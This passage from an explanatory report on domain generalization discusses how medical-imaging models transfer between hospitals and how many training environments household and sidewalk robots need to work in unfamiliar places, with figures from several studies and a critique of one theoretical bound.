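Rescaling the signals, which mainly corrects for differences in scanners and protocols, gained about one point. The new classifier gained much more, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the hospitals differ mainly in what their radiologists report. When Chinese radiologists reread scans labelled as hiatal hernia in another collection, they considered only 33.9% worth reporting as hiatal hernia. This is a concept shift, and a model could not learn a new hospital's reporting convention from any amount of outside data.

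Part of the classifier's gain may come from the change in method. The unchanged model matches scans to phrases, as CLIP does, and this was usually a few points less accurate than a trained classifier even at Stanford.

With 11,230 local scans, starting from the Stanford model added only 1.8 points over training from scratch. The gain should be larger for a hospital with fewer scans, though Li and colleagues did not vary the number.

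The labels cost little because language models extracted them from existing reports. A radiologist checked 565 of the labels from the Stanford reports and found only three clear false positives. Training the standard model takes 24 hours on one graphics card. In the section on Duke, the cost argument for shared models was based on a hypothetical budget for scans that experts have to label by hand. Cheap labels weaken that argument, but it still holds for scans without written reports.

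### Two hundred blood smears

A narrower task can need far fewer local images. In *Assessing Generalization Capabilities of Malaria Diagnostic Models from Thin Blood Smears*, Guillon, Biga and colleagues (2024) trained a network to find infected red blood cells in smartphone photographs taken through a microscope. An image counts as positive if the network marks at least one cell as infected.

A network trained on 665 images from a public collection classified 89.2% of that collection's test images correctly, but only 66.2% of images from a hospital in another country. Adding 671 of the hospital's images to the training data raised accuracy at the hospital to 92.0%, and most of the gain came from the first 200. Fine-tuning only the network's last layer on 200 images also worked well and gave the most consistent results.

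The added images mainly helped the hospital they came from and did much less for two others that supplied no training data. Accuracy stayed at 83.8% at one of these and rose from 80.7% to 84.4% at the other, a gain well within the margin of error.

Guillon and colleagues suggest that part of the original drop came from the fixed alarm threshold, because the network was less confident about infected cells in unfamiliar images. Setting a new threshold at each site might recover some of the accuracy with even fewer labels. The hospital's test images came from only 24 patients, so all these figures are rough.

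### Federated training

Hospitals that may not share patient data can still train a model together. In federated training, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends only the changes in the network's weights to a central server. If hospital $i$ changes the shared weights $w_t$ by $\Delta_i$ in round $t$, the server averages the changes of all $N$ hospitals and returns the result for the next round:

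$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_N}{N}$$

Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Federated Learning in Radiology*, did this at six German university hospitals. The model had to outline three kinds of lung abnormality on CT scans. At three of the hospitals, radiologists outlined the abnormalities by hand, and the table shows how well the model's outlines overlapped with theirs, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

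| Model | Munich | Essen | Frankfurt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local training | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Federated, by the other two hospitals only | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| The same, combined with the local model | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Federated, by all three | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| The same, combined with the local model | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

A model trained on data from the other two hospitals did as well as a locally trained model in Munich and Essen but much worse in Frankfurt. Combining outside and local models gave the best averages, as fine-tuning had in Anhui, but the differences are small compared with the margins of error.

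Hospitals with poor local models have more to gain from federated training. In Cologne, local training reached an overlap of only 0.08, while a federated model reached 0.39. But adding hospitals that label differently does not necessarily improve the model. Cologne belonged to a second group of three hospitals, where people corrected outlines drawn by software, while the first group drew them by hand. When all six hospitals trained together, the federated model's average overlap rose from 0.44 to 0.46 in Cologne's group but fell from 0.46 to 0.44 in the other.

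Federated training also adds work. Bujotzek and colleagues needed a separate contract with each hospital and had to settle whether a network's weights count as patient data. They installed software inside restricted hospital networks and restarted runs that had crashed, some because of nightly backups. Nobody could inspect all the data centrally, so they found some labelling errors only when the model did badly at a particular hospital.

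### Hospitals without labels

A hospital without labels cannot take any of the steps that helped in Anhui, because all of them, including rescaling the network's signals, used labels. Johnson and colleagues standardised each hospital's inputs by its own averages and spreads, which requires no labels, but this made no noticeable difference.

A hospital that lacks local data has to rely on a model from elsewhere, without knowing how well it works locally. In Johnson and colleagues' study, the transferred model's AUROC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933 across new hospitals. At one of them, 56 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted, and at another, 143 died. A more elaborate method would probably not help, because training on pooled data from varied hospitals did about as well as such methods on the clinical data.

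A few labels may not show which model is better if the disease is rare. Only 39 of Indiana's 3,807 labelled X-rays showed pneumonia, which left the AUROC with a margin of error of ±0.07. That is nearly twice CORAL's lead on the Spanish images over pooled training. For rare diseases, a hospital should check how many labelled positive cases it has, rather than how many images, before it decides between models.

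### When a local shortcut changes

A local model can rely on shortcuts too. Zech and colleagues trained a network at Mount Sinai to distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and it made no errors on 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a pneumonia model trained only at Mount Sinai could raise its score by recognising the scanner.

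This works until the hospital buys new scanners or moves the old ones. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with planted clues shows how badly the model could then fail. Their local model scored 0.963 by relying on the copied label. If the copy's link to the outcome later reversed, the model would be in the same position as the pooled one that scored 0.305. A real shortcut would usually be weaker than a copied label, so performance would usually fall less.

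The usual test on randomly chosen local patients cannot show whether a model relies on a local shortcut, because the shortcut also works for those patients. A hospital can check better by holding out data from the most recent months, or from one department or scanner, and testing the model on that. This treats parts of the hospital's data as separate environments. If the model fails on the held-out data, the hospital may do better with a model trained on data from several hospitals, or by fine-tuning on data from more of its own departments.

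Even a test at another hospital would not reveal some shortcuts. Many of the NIH's X-rays of collapsed lungs show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A network that relies on the tube could do well wherever doctors use the same treatment, but it would miss emergency department patients who have not yet been treated.

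## Robots in unfamiliar buildings: how many training environments are enough

A company that sells household robots has far more sites than a hospital group and can spend far less on each. Every home is an environment with its own furniture, lighting and drawer handles. The robots in this section learn by imitation. A person steers the robot, or a handheld copy of its gripper, through a task, and a model learns to output the same movements from the camera images. Felix and Yanase (2026), in *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume*, estimate that paying people to record these demonstrations costs roughly $50 to $200 per hour, so no company can afford to record them in every customer's kitchen.

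In experiments on short tasks, training in a few dozen environments was enough for success rates of around 90% in unfamiliar ones. Longer tasks have needed much more data. Where a model trained across many sites does badly, adding a little data from the site itself still helps a great deal.

### Measuring success in an unseen place

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports that a model's error on held-out recordings often did not correlate with its performance on a real robot. The researchers therefore ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots, in which a tester gave each step of a task up to 3 points. Pouring water, for example, has three steps: grasp the bottle, pour into a mug and put the bottle on a coaster. A robot that earns 3, 2 and 0 points scores 5/9, or 0.56, even though it failed the task. To limit bias, the tester evaluated several models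 in random order from identical starting positions.

Trials are slow, so most studies use only a handful of test places, and repeating a trial in the same room gives little information about other rooms. If a robot works in all of eight randomly chosen rooms, it could still, at 95% confidence, fail in up to 31% of all rooms. If it works in all of three randomly chosen homes, it could fail in up to 63% of all homes.

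### Thirty-two environments for a single task

The same study measured how the number of training environments affects the performance of models that learn only one task. The tasks were pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. For each task, the researchers recorded up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, using a different bottle or mouse in every environment. They trained models on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these environments and on varying shares of the demonstrations, then tested them in eight new environments with new objects.

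More environments kept improving the score, while more demonstrations soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 environments, scores levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations in total, which is 50 per environment in each case. If $S$ is the score and $M$ the number of environments, the shortfall from a perfect score roughly follows a power law:

$$1 - S = \beta M^{-a}$$

Each doubling of $M$ therefore removes the same fraction of the remaining shortfall. On the mouse task, a model trained in 32 environments scored 0.933, and the fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191. These figures imply that $a$ is about 0.5, so each doubling removes roughly 30% of the shortfall. The prediction extrapolates far beyond the data, which consist of six points at 32 environments or fewer. The researchers also had too few points to test whether the score levels off below 1.

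They then tried the recipe of 32 environments and 50 demonstrations each on two new tasks. Four people collected all the data in one afternoon. Success rates in new environments were 88% for folding a towel and 90% for unplugging a charger, similar to the 85% for pouring and 93% for the mouse task. The standard deviation across the eight test environments was 10 to 19 percentage points, so the robot could easily do much worse than average in a particular customer's home.

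Thirty-two training environments were enough only when the model used a pretrained vision network. The model scored 0.90 on pouring with the pretrained network, but 0.03 when the same network was trained from scratch. As with CLIP, images collected elsewhere provided some of the coverage.

*RoboPocket* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same upward trend on the mouse task with up to 64 environments and only 25 demonstrations in each.

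### Sidewalks in 35 countries

In *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026) got data from many more places by using recordings from an online game in which players remotely steer small sidewalk robots. The cleaned dataset contained 4,565 hours of recordings from 161 locations in 35 countries. They tested their models on routes in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana, and removed all training data from within 95 km of these routes. The robot had no map and had to reach a series of checkpoints 30 to 90 metres apart.

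Doubling the number of training locations reduced the share of failed segments by about 15%. At that rate, halving the failures takes about 20 times as many locations, whereas halving the shortfall on the mouse task takes about four times as many. More hours from the same locations made almost no difference, and two hours per location seemed to be enough. The choice of locations also mattered. Models trained on one set of eight did unusually badly because they got stuck spinning in circles on the Kenyan route.

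Suomela and colleagues also compared a model that had no local data with two that did:

| Training data | Interventions per 100 m | Distance to first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 153 other locations | 0.86 | 64 m |
| The same, plus 25 hours from each test location | 0.67 | 123 m |
| 25 hours from the test location only | 1.86 | 39 m |

The first two models completed similar shares of the segments. Suomela and colleagues conclude that diverse data can largely remove the need for local demonstrations. But the model with local data got almost twice as far before its first failure. Small differences per segment add up over a route, which matters if an operator has to send someone to rescue the robot when it fails. A robot that completes 70% of segments gets through 2.3 on average before it fails, and one that completes 80% gets through 4.

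Two flaws bias the comparison in opposite directions. At three of the four places, the local data included the test route itself, which probably makes local data look more useful than it would be on other streets nearby. The model trained only on data from the Botswanan town lowered the average for local training because it drove straight ahead and failed every segment, for reasons the researchers could not determine.

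By a rough calculation, a company with more than 24 sites would do less driving by adding training locations than by collecting local data at each site. Local data reduced interventions by 22%. If interventions fall by 15% with each doubling of locations, as failed segments do, the same reduction would take about three times as many locations, or 300 more. At two hours each, that is 600 hours of driving, the same as 25 hours at each of 24 sites. But Suomela and colleagues did not test smaller amounts of local data. If two hours per site were enough, the break-even point would be about 300 sites.

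Training in more locations may also fail to fix the most common failure. The model without local data failed mostly by leaving the route, for instance by taking a wrong turn at an intersection. Suomela and colleagues suspect that noisy compass readings in the training data and the lack of any longer-term planning caused these failures.

### Kitchens where the shared model fails

Recording demonstrations in person takes about the same effort at every new place. Torne, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning with Super-Linear Scaling*, used phone scans to build simulated copies of real kitchens, so nobody had to take a robot there. They trained models to put a bowl, mug or cup into a sink, using demonstrations people gave in the simulation. In eight real kitchens not in the training data, the success rate rose from 16% with 9 training environments to 60% with 56.

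People also had to give fewer demonstrations, because once the shared model worked in some new simulated kitchens, it could generate its own demonstrations there. People had to help only in the kitchens where training still failed. However, the computing took longer than recording real demonstrations would have.

A success rate of 60% is too low for a product, so the researchers also looked at kitchens where a model trained on 36 environments succeeded at most 20% of the time. In three such kitchens, ten local demonstrations raised the success rate by an average of 54 percentage points. In two kitchens, a video scan alone raised it by 55 points, because the model could train in a simulated copy of the kitchen made from the scan. The researchers chose kitchens with poor results, so some of the improvement could be luck, but hardly 50 points. A company might therefore ask customers to film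 their kitchens, which is much cheaper than sending someone to give demonstrations.

Fang and colleagues tested where extra data should come from. Their phone app displays the movement that a model is about to make, and the user records a correction if it looks wrong. They started with a model for sorting blocks and added corrections from one scene or from four:

| Corrections added | Score in the first scene | Score in the other three |
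|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 12 from the first scene | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 48 from the first scene | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 12 from each of the four scenes | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Twelve corrections collected in the first scene produced most of the gain there. Spreading 48 corrections over four scenes gave the best overall result, but the model had then trained on data from all four. When all 48 came from a single scene, the score in the others still rose from 0.66 to 0.87. More data from one place can apparently help elsewhere if it targets the model's mistakes, whereas extra ordinary demonstrations soon stop helping.

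### π0.5 and whole chores

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, covers longer chores. The model controls a wheeled robot with two arms. It first outputs the next step in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements for that step. The training data included about 400 hours of recordings from such robots in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including other types of robot and captioned images from the web.

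Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, using the same number of samples for each version to isolate the effect of the number of locations. They tested the versions in mock homes on four chores: putting dishes in the sink, putting items in a drawer, collecting laundry and making a bed. The score was roughly the share of steps completed. Performance generally improved with more locations, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as a model trained on data from the test homes.

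This is good evidence that a shared model can replace local data for some household chores, but it does not show that 104 homes are enough. Every version, including the one with three locations, had first trained on recordings from robot arms fixed to tables and other surfaces in an even wider range of homes. When Black and colleagues trained only on the wheeled robots' recordings, the model with 104 locations and the model trained on the test homes both did much worse.

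They also tried the full model in three real homes, where it did about as well as in the mock ones.

### Coverage and the domain shattering dimension

A simple model of coverage helps to explain why returns diminish. Felix and Yanase suppose that a robot meets situation $s$ with probability $P(s)$, and that each contributor's data include it with probability $q(s)$. With $K$ independent contributors, the expected share of situations missing from the data is

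$$\int P(s)\,\bigl(1-q(s)\bigr)^K\,ds$$

The first few training homes cover the common situations, but covering the rare ones takes far more homes. If one home in ten has a certain kind of drawer, the chance that 20 homes include none is 12%. For a kind found in one home in a thousand, the chance is 98%, and even after 1,000 homes it is 37%.

The formula describes what the data contain, but a robot may still fail in a situation it has seen or succeed in one it has not. Felix and Yanase predict that, for a fixed amount of data, adding contributors will improve success on real robots more than adding samples from existing contributors. They have not yet tested this prediction, and the business case for the robot and data platform they are developing depends on it.

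Dwork, Hu and Shao give a more general answer in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025). They say a model fails in an environment if its error rate there is above $\tau$, and does well if it is below $\tau - \alpha$. A group of environments is "shattered" if, for every way of dividing it in two, some available model does well in every environment in the first part and fails in every environment in the second. The domain shattering dimension $d$ is the size of the largest shattered group.

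A bright home and a dark home are shattered if one model works in both, another only in the bright home, another only in the dark home, and another in neither. They are not shattered if every model that works in the dark home also works in the bright one. When the dimension is low, a model's success in some environments is strong evidence about whether it will succeed in others.

Dwork and colleagues choose the model with the lowest worst-case error over $n$ training environments, as Group DRO tries to do. With probability $1-\delta$, the share of new environments in which it fails is at most on the order of

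$$\frac{d\,\log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

They also prove that, in general, no method can guarantee a share much below $d/n$. If $d = 5$, and we ignore the unknown constants and the small term for $\delta$, the upper limit is 24% with 1,000 homes and 4% with 10,000. With 100 homes it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

The bound needs three assumptions:

- The training environments are a random sample from the same distribution as the future ones. Homes near a company's office would not qualify.
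- Some available model does well in every environment.
- Each training environment supplies enough data to measure a model's error there accurately.

Everything else can differ between environments. The guarantee does not cover pooled training, which can select a model that performs well on average but fails in many homes, as in the camera-trap example.

The main obstacle for a company planning its data collection is that $d$ is unknown. Dwork and colleagues put an upper limit on $d$ using the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is, but the VC dimension of a large neural network is enormous. The bound is more useful for how quickly it falls, which is almost in proportion to $1/n$ and much faster than the 15% per doubling on sidewalks. However, the bound applies to environments in which a model fails, whereas the sidewalk figure is for failed segments. The second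 assumption may also be false for the sidewalk robots, because a model without a map may not be able to choose the right turn everywhere.

### Guarantees from few environments

Zheng's *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) claims a guarantee even when data are scarce, provided that training includes a strong enough penalty on complex models. With $E$ environments, $N$ examples from each and a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the claimed limit on how much a model's loss can rise from the training data to new environments is

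$$\left(\frac{c}{\lambda E N} + \beta^*\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2EN}} \;+\; 2\sqrt{2}\,M\,\bar d$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\beta^*$ is a remainder that Zheng takes to be small, $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\bar d$ is the average distance between the training and new environments, on a scale from 0 to 0.83.

The first part of the theorem does not hold as stated. The proof multiplies the deviation in a standard inequality by $EN$ without adjusting the matching constant. A counterexample is 100 environments with one example each, where each loss is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average loss is at least 0.05 above its expected value about 18% of the time, but the theorem's bound on this probability is below $e^{-5000}$.

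Even a corrected version would help little in deciding how many homes to visit. The first part depends only on the product $EN$, so 100 demonstrations from each of 10 homes count the same as 10 from each of 100, contrary to the robot experiments. The second part does not shrink with more data from the same environments. Once $\bar d$ is above 0.35, the second part exceeds the largest possible loss, which makes the limit uninformative. Zheng acknowledges that training cannot reduce this part and gives no rule for choosing $\lambda$.

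### Tasks that allow hundreds of environments

The number of environments a company can afford depends mainly on how long a demonstration takes and what equipment it needs. Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-Anchored Policies*, used a handheld gripper with an iPhone attached, small enough to carry in a backpack. They recorded 20,365 demonstrations in 424 environments in only 23 hours of recording, or about four seconds per demonstration and three minutes per environment, not counting travel. A person or a vision-language model first marks the point the robot should touch, and a separate model for each task then carries out the task.

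| Task | Training environments | Recorded per environment | Result in unseen places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing doors and drawers | 48 | 2.5 minutes | 96% success |
| Opening doors and drawers | 87 | 3 minutes | 81% success |
| Picking up objects | 289 | 3 minutes | 83% success |
| Household chores (π0.5) | about 100 | about 4 hours | similar to training on the test homes |
| Sidewalk navigation | 153 | about 24 hours | 0.86 interventions per 100 m |

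(The first three rows are from Cui and colleagues and count single attempts.)

The number of training environments needed depends on the task. With 48 environments, robots closed doors in 96% of attempts, but with 289 they picked up objects in only 83%, probably because objects vary more than doors do. A model trained for one task can also outperform a general model on that task. With the same type of robot arm, Cui and colleagues' model picked up objects in 81% of attempts, compared with 25% for a version of π0.5.

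Cleaning a whole kitchen is much harder to cover this way, and Black and colleagues consider it infeasible to record every plausible scenario. Simulation can replace some visits, but Torne and colleagues note that it cannot yet reproduce liquids and soft objects accurately, so it is unsuitable for many chores. Large collections of driving data already exist, but Suomela and colleagues point out that driving models are hard to test because their mistakes on a real road are dangerous.

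Some companies can avoid the problem by recording parts of a task with cheaper equipment. Physical Intelligence took its fixed arms to more homes than its wheeled robots because the arms are lighter and easier to transport. When Black and colleagues left the fixed arms' recordings out of training, π0.5 did significantly worse at household chores, even though it never uses a fixed arm to clean a room.
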